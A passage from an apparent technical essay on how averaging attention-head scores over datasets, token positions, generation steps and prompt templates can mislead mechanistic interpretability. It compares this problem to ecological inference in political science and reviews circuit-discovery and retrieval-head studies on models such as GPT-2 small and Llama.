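Causal scores have no natural limits, so the method gives no bounds unless the reader knows limits from another source. Even then, the bounds can be very wide. Suppose a head's effect on the logit difference always lies between −5 and 5, and averages 0.5 on a dataset in which 80% of prompts are type A. The average for type-A prompts could be anywhere from −0.625 to 1.875, so the reader can't tell whether the head helps or hurts on those prompts on average.

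Bounds are usually wide in social science too. McCartan and Kuriwaki write that the ranges for different groups almost always overlap in practice (*Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, 2025). Researchers who want a single number have to add an assumption.

### Goodman's regression

Goodman, also writing in 1953, compared areas with different mixes of groups. The method assumes that each group behaves the same way everywhere. For heads, this means that $A_d$ and $B_d$ have the same values, $A$ and $B$, in every dataset, and the accounting identity becomes a straight line:

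$$S_d = B + (A - B)\,p_d$$

Three datasets of equal size might contain type A prompts in proportions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and have average scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, respectively.

1. Plot each average against the share of type A.
2. Fit a line. Each rise of 0.3 in the share goes with a fall of 0.3 in the average, so the slope is −1.
3. Extend the line to a share of 0, where its height is $B = 1$.
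4. Extend it to a share of 1, where its height is $A = 0$.

The head apparently retrieves perfectly on type B and never on type A. The line passes through all three points, which may look like strong support. But at least two other accounts fit the averages equally well:

| Share of type A | Published average | Goodman's account: A, B | No difference within datasets: A, B | Type A ahead: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
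| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.25, 0 |
| All prompts | 0.5 | 0, 1 | 0.38, 0.62 | 0.6, 0.4 |

In the second account, prompt type makes no difference within any dataset. Type B has the higher overall average only because more of its prompts are in the dataset where the head does well on everything. In the third account, the head does better on type A in every dataset, the opposite of what the regression implies. Adding more prompts to each dataset wouldn't help us tell which account is right, because the published averages are identical in all three.

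The second account corresponds to the neighbourhood model, which the statistician David Freedman and others proposed in 1991 as an alternative to Goodman's regression. Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1998), in *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*, illustrate it with a precinct of 100 Hispanic and 400 non-Hispanic voters, in which a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes. Hispanic voters are a fifth of the electorate, so the model attributes a fifth of the candidate's votes, or 18, to them. The bounds alone allow that number to be anywhere from 0 to 90.

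The regression can give badly wrong results on real elections. Kuriwaki and McCartan give the example of George Wallace, the segregationist candidate for US president in 1968. In North Carolina, Wallace did better in counties with larger Black populations, so a fitted line would suggest that Black voters favoured him. But in a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. White support for Wallace was higher in the counties where more Black people lived.

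McCartan and Kuriwaki explain that the groups' behaviour can vary from place to place, as long as the variation is unrelated to the mix of groups. If it is related, the direction of the error is sometimes predictable. Ansolabehere and Rivers show in *Bias in Ecological Regression* that if groups vote more cohesively where they are more concentrated, the regression tends to exaggerate the difference between them. The same would happen with heads if, for example, a head responded more strongly to code in datasets that were mostly code. According to Kuriwaki and McCartan, Goodman's original paper warned against simply assuming that behaviour is constant.

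### King's method and the dispute over it

In his 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, the political scientist Gary King combined the bounds with a statistical model. The unknown pair $(A_d, B_d)$ can be plotted as a point in a square with sides from 0 to 1, and each published average confines the pair to a line across the square. King assumed that the pairs for all areas come from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at the edges of the square, and estimated its position and shape from the lines. He then estimated each area's pair from the part of the distribution that lies along its line.

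King's method gives an estimate for each area and always keeps it between 0 and 1, whereas Goodman's regression gives only overall estimates and can return impossible values, such as a negative vote share. The book also made the stronger claim that the method usually gives accurate answers even where aggregation causes older methods to fail.

Freedman, Klein and colleagues tested King's method on data for which they knew the true values. Its estimates were far from those values and similar to those of Goodman's regression, while the neighbourhood model was more accurate. King had presented the diagnostics as a way to detect failed assumptions, but they were unreliable.

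King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the reviewers had misunderstood or misrepresented the earlier literature, his approach and their own analyses. He also complained that they had refused to share their data and software when he and the journal's editor asked. The reviewers answered in *Rejoinder to King* that the method works when its assumptions hold, but that its diagnostics don't separate likely successes from likely failures. In their view, one can't in general infer how subgroups behave from aggregate data, because different values fit the data equally well.

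Later work supports the critics on that central point. Kuriwaki and McCartan rewrite King's basic model as a regression and show that it relies on the same assumption as Goodman's, since the cloud has to be the same whatever the mix of groups. An extended model in King's book adds variables that can relax this assumption. Cho, in *If the Assumption Fits*, agrees that it corrects some of the limitations but finds it difficult to apply properly in most cases. The neighbourhood model did well in the 1998 tests, but it isn't a general answer either, because it assumes that groups within an area don't differ, and that difference is often what a researcher wants to measure.

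Kuriwaki and McCartan also ran a large test of their own, using the race and party registration that North Carolina publishes for every voter. They gave each method only the totals for 2,465 precincts and compared its estimates with the true figures from the individual records.

| Registered as Democrats | Actual | Goodman | King | Regression with extra variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White voters | 19.5% | 17.5% | 13.8% | 17.6% |
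| Black voters | 73.8% | 84.8% | 85.7% | 83.7% |
| Hispanic voters | 33.2% | 8.1% | 85.9% | 32.1% |

For Hispanic voters, Goodman's regression estimate was 25 points too low and King's estimate was 53 points too high. Their standard errors were only 0.3 and 1.2 points, so a reader without the true figure would have had no warning of these errors. No precinct was more than 27% Hispanic, so every method had to extrapolate a long way to a hypothetical all-Hispanic precinct.

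The last column shows results from a method that McCartan and Kuriwaki developed, which adjusts for characteristics of each precinct such as income, education and distance from a city. It did far better for Hispanic voters but was still 10 points too high for Black voters. They mainly recommend including variables that explain why a group behaves differently in different places, so that the remaining differences are plausibly unrelated to the mix of groups. But if a variable closely tracks that mix, controlling for it leaves little independent variation from which to estimate each group's behavior. In the Wallace example, controlling for the share of a county's population that was enslaved in 1860 would make the assumption more believable, but that share predicts the Black share of the population so well that the estimates would become very unstable.

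Freedman, Klein and colleagues' objection still holds in a slightly weaker form. McCartan and Kuriwaki agree that researchers can't check the key assumption directly, because they don't observe how each group behaves in each area. But the assumption implies that, with the other variables held fixed, the averages should follow a straight line as the mix changes, and McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a test of this. They describe the test as approximate and of limited power, and primarily recommend sensitivity analysis, which calculates how far the conclusion would move if the assumption were wrong by a given amount. In the three-dataset example, a test for a straight line can't distinguish the three accounts, because the points are exactly on a line in all of them.

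Others have returned to computing bounds. *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification*, which King co-wrote, lets each group's behaviour change linearly with an area's mix of groups and reports a range instead of a single estimate. Elzayn and colleagues narrow the range by making assumptions only about signs. One assumption is that the difference between groups within an area has the same sign as the effect of living among more members of a group. They studied Covid-19 vaccination in US counties, where Republicans seemed likely both to be more hesitant than their Democratic neighbours and to live under local policies that discouraged vaccination. About a million individual health records supported both signs. The estimated vaccination rates were 61% to 81% for Democrats and 33% to 56% for Republicans, and the range for the gap was about 67% narrower than with the Duncan–Davis bounds.

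Under the same assumption, type B's overall lead for the three datasets would be between 0.24 (the neighbourhood model's figure) and 1 (Goodman's). Without that assumption, the lead could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.

### From voters to attention heads

In a study of heads, the dataset corresponds to the district, the prompt to the voter, the prompt type to the group, and the per-input score to the vote. Token types can also serve as groups. *Structural Inference* (2025) studied small language models using susceptibility, a score that measures how a head responds when the data shifts slightly towards a given dataset. One head had an unusually negative score on a dataset of computer code, and the scores for individual tokens showed that a primary reason was its strong response to a single token, the space. A reader with only the dataset averages could have seen that the head was unusual on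 code, but not that the space token was largely responsible.

The analogy is weakest in its most important assumption, that the head's average score on each prompt type is the same across datasets. Researchers often build datasets from different templates, and a template usually sets the length, vocabulary, answer position and mix of prompt types together. Suppose that type A prompts ask about numbers, type B prompts ask about names, and datasets with more type A prompts also use longer texts. If the head retrieves less well from long texts, its scores on both types will fall as the share of type A rises, and the regression will wrongly attribute the fall to the questions about numbers.

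A simple sensitivity analysis shows how much this matters. Let $\delta$ be the change in both types' scores, due to the template alone, between a dataset with no type A prompts and one with nothing else. The slope of the fitted line is then

$$\text{slope} = (A - B) + \delta$$

where $A - B$ is the difference between the types within a dataset. The slope in the example is −1. If $\delta$ is 0, the whole slope is due to prompt type, as Goodman's method assumes. If $\delta$ is −0.5, the true difference is half as large, and if $\delta$ is −1 there is none. The averages contain no information about $\delta$, so a reader would have to estimate it in some other way, perhaps by testing an open model on texts of different lengths.

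Adjusting for text length is the obvious remedy, but it requires more datasets, and length and prompt type must vary separately across them. Kuriwaki and McCartan had data from thousands of precincts, whereas the retrieval-head experiments of Wu and colleagues used three sets of needle, question and background text. With three averages, a regression that already estimates $A$ and $B$ can estimate at most one more quantity, and doing so leaves no data to check the fit.

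The sign assumption from the vaccination study is also harder to justify for attention heads. Counties have policies and social norms that can amplify a difference between the parties. Prompts in a dataset don't influence one another in this way, and there is no general reason for a template's effect to have the same sign as a prompt type's effect.

Averages over smaller units can give better estimates. Kuriwaki and McCartan note that estimates from precincts tend to be better than estimates from counties, because some precincts consist almost entirely of one group. For attention heads, this is a reason to look for results reported by template. If all the prompts from one template are of type A, their average is the type-A average for that template. That average may not hold for type-A prompts from other templates.

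Head scores by prompt type are usually missing only because researchers didn't publish them. Researchers could fix this with little extra reporting, by giving the number of prompts of each type in each dataset and each head's average score on them. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, with two prompt types and three datasets, this would take 864 averages and six counts. Readers could then reconstruct the published averages, compare the types within each dataset, and recalculate the overall average for a different mix of prompts. If researchers also published the standard deviation of each head's scores on each type, readers could limit the share of prompts of that type on which the head might have no effect or the opposite effect.

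However, the laboratory has to report an average for each combination of prompt types, not just for each type. Suppose it tests a head on equal numbers of short code, long code, short prose and long prose prompts, and reports an average of 0.5 each for code, prose, short prompts and long prompts. The head might score 0.5 on all four combinations, or it might score 1 on short code and long prose and 0 on the other two. The reported averages would be the same in both cases, which is Robinson's problem of the missing overlaps.

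## Experiments on averaging over token positions and generation steps

Researchers who can run a model can test the effect of averaging directly by scoring the same prompts with and without it. Haklay and colleagues did this for token positions in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, scoring connections rather than whole heads. A connection, or edge, links a component to a later one that reads its output. Edge attribution patching estimates how much a connection matters using the same gradient shortcut as attribution patching. It takes the difference between the earlier component's output on the original prompt and on a comparison prompt, and multiplies it by the gradient at the later component's input. Each connection gets one score per token position, and the usual method adds these up.

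### How sums over positions change the ranking

Three invented connections show what can go wrong:

| Connection | Scores at five positions | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | +10, −9, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 19 | 10 |
| Concentrated | +12, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Spread | +3, +3, +3, +3, +3 | 15 | 15 | 3 |

A different connection ranks first in each column. The plain sum ranks the opposed connection last because that connection's two large effects cancel, and it ranks the spread connection first even though none of that connection's effects is large.

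Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. To test for cancellation, they ranked all connections in two ways, first by the sum of absolute scores over positions and prompts, and then by adding the signed scores over positions within each prompt before taking absolute values. Scores at different positions can cancel only in the second ranking, and scores from different prompts can't cancel in either. Among the top 1% of connections, 17.1% differed between the rankings. To control for sampling variation, they applied a single ranking method to three subsets of the data, and 3.9% differed. For the top 10% of connections, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%.

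For the second problem, which they call overestimation, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any position. Between these two measures, 17.5% of the top 1% differed, compared with 3.6% in the control.

About one in six of the highest-ranked connections depends on how the researcher combines positions. That is far more than noise would explain, though most of the list stays the same. The figures come from one task and one small model. They count connections that cross a cutoff, and a small change in score may be enough to cross it.

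The word "overestimation" also assumes a particular definition of importance. A small effect at every position can add up to a large effect on the output. To a first approximation, the plain sum gives the effect of replacing a connection at all positions at once. Replacing the opposed connection this way would make little difference, but it would be wrong to conclude that the connection has little effect at every position.

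### Scoring each position separately

To build circuits that distinguish positions, Haklay and colleagues had to score the connections that cross them, which run through each head's queries, keys and values. Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, works as follows for a head at position $i$:

1. Replace one query, key or value with its counterpart from the comparison prompt.
2. Recompute the head's attention weights and output, which gives $h_i^*$ in place of $h_i$.
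3. Multiply the change, $h_i^* - h_i$, by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the head's output.
4. Starting from the output at the last position, repeatedly add the connection with the largest absolute score that leads into the circuit.
5. Remove anything that doesn't trace back to the input tokens.

Recomputing the attention weights in step 2 also avoids the error that *AtP* describes for a saturated softmax, but it makes the graph much larger. The graph has about 590,000 connections for GPT-2 small on a typical indirect object prompt and 26 million for Llama 3 8B.

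A token position has the same role in every prompt only if all prompts come from one rigid template. For other datasets, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. For example, "war" fills the subject span in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", and "Black Plague", which has more tokens, can fill the same span in another prompt. The method adds up the scores within each span and averages these sums over prompts. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write and apply the schemas. Its schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those from human-written schemas, provided that it was also given a list of the tokens to which the studied model was most sensitive.

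The position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore position. Faithfulness was the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave the same top answer. The tests covered the indirect object task in both models, a task in GPT-2 small that requires a later year than the one given, and a gender-bias task in Llama 3 8B. On the year task, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as those that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

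Part of this reduction would occur even without cancellation. A circuit that ignores position must keep a connection at every position or at none, so it retains many copies that do nothing. The faithfulness results support separating positions, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from recovering connections that summing over positions had hidden.

The method also leaves some averaging in place. It adds signed scores within each span and across prompts, so they can still cancel. Much also depends on the schema, which needs its spans in a fixed order. Haklay and colleagues therefore treated the two name orders of the indirect object task as separate datasets, because a single schema would have had to put both names in one span and mix their signals.

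For the gender-bias task, Haklay and colleagues used only prompts on which Llama 3 8B gave the stereotyped, wrong answer. Small circuits nevertheless often gave the right answer, and the bias returned as the circuits grew, especially when the method separated positions. A single faithfulness figure would miss this change. The researchers suggest that some components push towards both answers, but they didn't examine the components individually.

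### Why the amount of cancellation varies by task

*AtP* had reported in 2024 that scores also cancel across prompts. Its measure for a component is

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x s(h,x)\right|}{\sum_x \left|s(h,x)\right|}$$

which is 0 if every per-input score has the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. The invented two-way head, which raises the logit difference on 60% of prompts and lowers it on the rest, would get 0.62. On 120 pairs of indirect object prompts, cancellation was frequent enough that the method takes absolute values before averaging. *AtP* doesn't measure how many important components this rescues.

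The experimenter's choice of prompts sometimes creates the cancellation. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied the position-aware method to models that rate text. Its prompt pairs ran in both directions, so a component could raise the rating in one pair and lower it in another while performing the same function. Adding the raw scores would have cancelled much of the signal, so the study corrected the signs before adding the scores.

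The most detailed check of how much scores cancel across token positions is in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), whose main finding is that circuits with different structures can compute the same thing. In its task, the model sees five random words, a sixth word and ten distractors, then the first five words again, and must produce the sixth. In five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, adding signed scores over positions cancelled only 7% to 13% of the total absolute score.

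This figure can't be compared directly with the 17.1% for GPT-2 small, which is the share of top connections that change. A small loss in total score could still reorder the connections near a cutoff. But the design of the copying task explains why there was little to cancel. The original and comparison prompts differ only in the five repeated words at the end, so the scores at all earlier positions are exactly zero. The final position, where the model makes its prediction, accounts for 64% to 74% of the absolute score. Even so, 52% to 72% of the total could cancel if every other score had the opposite sign to the final one. The observed figure is much lower, so most of the remaining scores must have the same sign as the final one.

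The indirect object task offers more opportunity for opposite signs. Its comparison prompts change all the names, which are at different positions and have opposing roles. The logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's, so information that identifies Mary tends to raise it and information that favours John lowers it. One connection could therefore plausibly raise the difference at one name and lower it at the other.

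*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, also reports that cancellation over positions didn't appear to be the limiting factor in its examples, though it did not measure this. Its method chooses what to include using separate scores for each position and adds them up only afterwards, to make the graph readable, so cancellation can't remove anything during selection.

### Retrieval heads from one generated token to the next

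A model generates one token per step, so averaging over generation steps also averages over token positions. The retrieval score does this by pooling all the tokens of the needle, the short sentence that the model has to find in a long text.

Wu and colleagues saw some of the variation that averaging conceals. They found 12 always-active heads in their long-context version of Llama-2-7B and 36 in Yi-6B-200K, while weaker heads copied only certain phrases, such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park". The heads at the top of the fixed ranking were still causally important. When the researchers masked (disabled) the top 50, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. When only the strongest heads were masked, models often retrieved part of the needle sentence and omitted the rest.

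Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* that a fixed list misses the heads that retrieve information at a given generation step. Their needle contained a random identifier that the model couldn't have memorised. Following Wu and colleagues' copying rule, they counted a head as active at each step if its strongest attention was on the needle token being generated. They compared the active heads with a fixed list of the 20 heads most often active overall.

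| Model | Active heads per step | Heads active at some step | Overlap with fixed top 20 (Jaccard) | Active heads that are in the fixed top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | at least 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | at least 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | at least 89% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | at least 99% |
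| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | at least 99% |

The last column is calculated from the figures Lin and colleagues published. When they extended the fixed list from 20 heads to 100 in Llama 3.1 8B, the Jaccard index fell from 0.35 to 0.12, and they concluded that the active heads don't simply rotate within a slightly larger fixed pool. But the index had to fall, because an average step has only 13 active heads, and even if all 13 were on the list of 100, the index would be only 0.13. The two sets together contain at least 100 heads, so the number they share is at least 100 times the index, or 12.4 of 13. Nearly all the active heads at an average step therefore come from the top tenth of the fixed ranking.

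With 13 active heads and a list of 20, even an index of 0.35 means that about 8.6 heads are shared, or two thirds of the active ones. The figure of 238 heads is also less striking than it seems, because it includes every head that met the definition even once and so can only rise with more steps. At least 138 of them are outside the top 100, and together those heads account for less than 5% of all activity.

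The yes-or-no score itself adds variation. A head that gives the right token 30% of its attention is active if no other position gets more, but inactive if one gets 31%. Lin and colleagues found that the sets of active heads at adjacent steps had a Jaccard index of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B, and interpreted this as frequent turnover. A fixed pool of 30 heads, each active on a random 43% of steps, would give nearly the same index, about 0.27, and the same 13 active heads per step.

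Real heads don't activate at random. Lin and colleagues trained small networks to predict the active heads from the model's final hidden state, its internal vector just before it chooses a token. The predictions were fairly accurate, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.80 to 0.86. Some of that accuracy follows from how active heads are defined, because the hidden state determines the next token and a head counts as active only if it attends to that token.

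### Masking the heads that are active at a given step

To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran the model normally at each step, identified the active heads, masked them and generated the token again. In Llama 3.1 8B, this almost eliminated correct answers at every text length and needle position. Masking the same average number of heads, chosen either from the top of the fixed list or at random, reduced accuracy far less.

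The first intervention is stronger than the second because it masks heads that are attending to the token needed at that step. The second masks about 13 heads, many of which are inactive at that step, and on average leaves at least four of the 13 or so active heads unmasked. We would expect this weaker effect even if all retrieval heads were interchangeable. Most of the active heads are also on the fixed list, so masking the active heads largely tests the fixed list too.

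In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues masked growing numbers of active heads. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20, although other heads became active, including roughly five to seven from the fixed top 20. They take this as evidence that fixed heads can't replace the active ones. But by then they had disabled more heads than are active at an average step, including the fixed heads that were already copying, so the result shows only that the remaining heads couldn't compensate. The scoring was also strict, since one wrong character in the identifier counted as complete failure.

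A more balanced test would mask equal numbers of currently active heads on the fixed list and off it. Another test would mask the heads that were active at a different step of the same answer. If that did as much damage as masking the currently active heads, it would matter little which particular heads are active at each step.

Lin and colleagues also used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. A definition based on copying is too narrow for these questions, so they scored each head by the share of its attention that went to the relevant facts. The score excluded attention to the first and most recent tokens, which often get attention regardless of content. Different heads again scored highest at different steps, and masking those heads hurt performance more than masking a fixed set. Because this score is graded, the variation is less likely to be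 just a product of the yes-or-no rule, but the masking comparison has the same imbalance.

Their retrieval-augmented generation test is fairer. The model can't see the source text until it needs information, and then it sees only the passages that five chosen heads attend to most. A small network predicted the best heads for each step, while the alternative method always used the same five. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

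| Model | Heads chosen at each step | Fixed heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6 | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.4 | 42.8 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 28.6 | 27.8 | 21.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.4 | 27.8 | 27.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.2 | 18.6 | 8.6 |

Choosing heads at each step clearly helped one model and hurt another. If the test had 500 questions, as the rounding of the scores suggests, the leads for Qwen3 and Llama 2 are only three or four questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lead fell from 5.8 points with five heads to 0.6 with ten and 1.0 with twenty. With ten or twenty heads, both methods did much worse than with five and only slightly better than random heads, whose scores barely changed. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to forcing heads that weren't retrieving to take part.

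Their experiments still show that activity varies within a single answer, and that a short fixed list omits about a third of the heads copying at a typical step. We therefore can't tell from a head's high average retrieval score whether it is active at a given step. The experiments don't show that any head changes its mechanism, because a head that always looks for the next token to copy would also be active at some steps and idle at others, depending on whether it found one.

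### When the variation occurs

Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, used a graded score to find out which steps differ. They wanted to save memory by discarding stored information about earlier tokens from heads that wouldn't need it. They scored each head by the largest attention weight it gave to any one prompt token, again excluding the first and most recent ones. They then ranked the heads by their total score over the whole answer and checked how well the scores at a single early step predicted that ranking.

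Scores from the end of the prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with the full ranking, compared with 0.77 for the first generated token. On a programming benchmark, the correlation for the first generated token was only 0.41. Answers on this benchmark began with about five formatting tokens, such as code markers and keywords, and the correlation rose to 0.77 at the first content token. Go and Park conclude that the active heads change mainly between reading the prompt and writing the answer, and on formatting tokens, and are otherwise stable. However, a correlation of 0.77 is also consistent with some variation between content tokens.

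Taking head scores from the prompt instead of the first content token lowered Go and Park's accuracy from 89.3% to 78.7% on a long-text benchmark, using Llama 3.1 8B and a tenth of the usual memory. Fixed lists prepared in advance by other researchers were often competitive. The better of two fixed-list methods reached 81.6% on the same benchmark, against 89.9% for Go and Park's full method. But on the programming benchmark with Mistral 7B, that fixed-list method scored higher than theirs, 36.6% against 31.1%.

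How widely a head spreads its attention may be stable even if the steps at which it retrieves something vary. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) examined this spread in the retrieval heads of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a larger model. One head consistently needed far fewer tokens than two others at text lengths of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The paper treats this tendency as intrinsic to each head.

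## Experiments on different prompts for the same task

People group prompts into one task when a person can solve them all the same way. Researchers then average head scores across all the templates in the group, which makes sense only if the model also handles the prompts alike. Several experiments have compared what a model does on different versions of one task, most often the indirect object task.

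### The same heads on harder prompts

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reported an early result that looked reassuring. It tested GPT-2 small on indirect object prompts in which both names repeat. One version inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives Mary the drink, and another mentions Mary a third time. According to the 2022 account, GPT-2 picks the name that isn't repeated, so the account should fail on these prompts.

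| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The model still preferred the right name, but the circuit on its own did better than the model because of how it was evaluated. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with averages. In the original circuit, the only route from a name into the heads that detect repetition starts at the second "John", so this ablation hid Mary's repetition and left only John's. In the full model, several of these heads split their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

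Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits for the new prompts. The circuits they found contained all 26 original heads and added 10 or 20 connections, so the original connections made up 92% or 85% of each circuit. Some of this overlap comes from the method, which started with the original circuit and added to it, but the same heads also had the largest effects in separate patching experiments.

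Both the model and the new circuit did better when Mary came first, and the overall logit difference looked like an average of the results for the two name orders. This fits a single mechanism less neatly. Head 2.2 attended more to the token after whichever name came first. A list of heads can't show whether the name orders involve different mechanisms, because one head can respond to different signals on different prompts.

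### Tracing a single prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) compares the signals themselves. Its method, ACC++, identifies why a head attends from one token to another on a single prompt.

Multiplying the head's query and key matrices gives a single matrix, and singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, splits that matrix into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$. Before scaling and the softmax, the match between position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ is

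$$x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(x_j\cdot v_k)$$

A term in this sum is large and positive if the current position's vector has a dot product with $u_k$, and the earlier position's vector a dot product with $v_k$, that are both large in magnitude and have the same sign. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs of directions. Each dot product is itself a sum of contributions, one from each earlier component that wrote to the residual stream. Franco and colleagues call the part of a component's output that lies along such directions a signal.

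For a given head and pair of tokens, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model once on the prompt and store the activations.
2. List every candidate signal, meaning every combination of an earlier component and a direction. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500.
3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, allowing for competition from other tokens in the softmax.
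4. Remove the strongest candidate, recalculate the attention weight, and repeat until the weight falls below a threshold.
5. Keep the removed signals as the explanation, and apply the same procedure to any heads that wrote them.

The method does this separately for the query side, which encodes what to attend to from the current position, and the key side, which encodes what the earlier positions contain. For indirect object prompts, the threshold is 2.5 times the average attention weight, or about 0.17 at the end of a 15-token prompt. Tracing starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer. It produces a circuit for one prompt in which every connection carries a signal along known directions.

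ACC++ doesn't need a comparison prompt or an average over other prompts. But removing a signal amounts to zero ablation along one direction, so a signal that is identical on every prompt can still count as a cause. The threshold applies to attention rather than to the model's answer. Franco and colleagues checked the answer separately and found that changing these signals affected task performance more than changing random ones. The method also doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to write a signal.

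The circuits are fairly small. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, they average 154 connections, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method, and most signals use a single direction.

### Name order, wording and head 9.9

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 indirect object prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and the two name orders. They traced a circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly and grouped the circuits by how many pairs of connection and direction they shared.

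In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two distinct clusters, one for each name order, with no clear subdivision by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters based on wording, with little sign of a split by name order. Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, showed neither pattern clearly. The clusters were also harder to see when the researchers compared only which heads and feed-forward layers each circuit contained, so a study that records only a list of heads may miss a split that is visible in the signals.

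Circuits in different clusters can still perform similar computations. In Pythia, the circuits for "working at the store" and "commuting to the station" fell into different clusters, but representative circuits from the two were highly similar. One difference was that head 4.5 was active at an additional position in the "commuting" circuit, attending to the second "to". Franco and colleagues suggest that the model has to distinguish the "to" in "commuting to" from the "to" that introduces the recipient.

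The split in GPT-2 seems more extensive, and head 9.9 is the best evidence. It is one of the name movers in the 2022 account and copies the right name in both name orders, so an average copying score describes its output well. But the signals that direct its attention differ between the two orders.

For the order in which the repeated name comes first, the representative prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The trace runs as follows:

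1. Four earlier heads write a signal at "Kelly" that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair".
2. Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at the final "to".
3. The two signals match in head 9.9, which attends to "Kelly" and copies the name.

In the other order, the representative prompt was "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". The answer, Justin, is the first item in the pair, so a signal for the second item can't identify it. The labelling system described the signals that lead head 9.9 to "Justin" more vaguely, as marking parallel structures and tokens that complete a sequence.

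Franco and colleagues added up the query-side signals reaching head 9.9 in each prompt and compared the directions of the two totals. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, was negative. An invented example with a single direction shows how opposed signals can produce the same behaviour:

| | Query signal at "to" | Key signal at the right name | Contribution to the match |
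|---|---|---|---|
| Right name first | −2 | −1.5 | +3 |
| Right name second | +2 | +1.5 | +3 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | +3 |

The head attends equally strongly to the right name in both rows. Any score based on its attention or output would be the same for both, so a researcher would see no variation in the scores to suggest a difference. Averaging the signals would be more misleading, because it would suggest that the head reads nothing along this direction, although the head depends on it in every prompt.

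The invented example could also have a simpler explanation. A single direction could encode whether the answer came first or second, with its sign indicating which. The head would then follow the same rule in both orders, and only the sign would change. In that case, we would expect the key-side signals to be opposed too, as in the table. Franco and colleagues found that the similarity between the key-side signals was near zero, which suggests that the head reads partly different information in the two orders. This isn't conclusive, because each total combines several signals, and a shared signal could offset an opposed one.

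The mechanisms for the two prompts differ in how they tell the right name from the wrong one, but they share some signals. In both prompts, the same five feed-forward layers mark the right name as a proper noun, which helps direct attention to it.

The detailed comparison uses one representative prompt per cluster, and the two prompts differ in wording as well as name order. Wording is unlikely to explain the result, since it had little influence on GPT-2's clusters. The signal labels are less certain, because a language model wrote them after reading the text snippets where each signal was strongest. Franco and colleagues call such interpretations suggestive. The "second item" label is at least plausible, since that signal's snippets included the "2" in "IRS-2" after "IRS-1", and variables named "y" after ones named "x". In a larger automatic test, the labels were enough to tell a signal's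 strongest snippets from random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

A more direct test would remove the "second item" signal from many prompts, with the names in both orders. If the two mechanisms are distinct, head 9.9 should fail to attend to the right name only when that name comes second.

The same pattern of shared heads and different signals appears across languages. Franco and colleagues translated English indirect object prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same components were active in all four languages, but the circuits clustered first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and distance in the language family tree. This correlation is tentative because four languages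 give only six pairs, though it was similar in Gemma-2 2B (0.84).

### Two tasks in one faithful circuit

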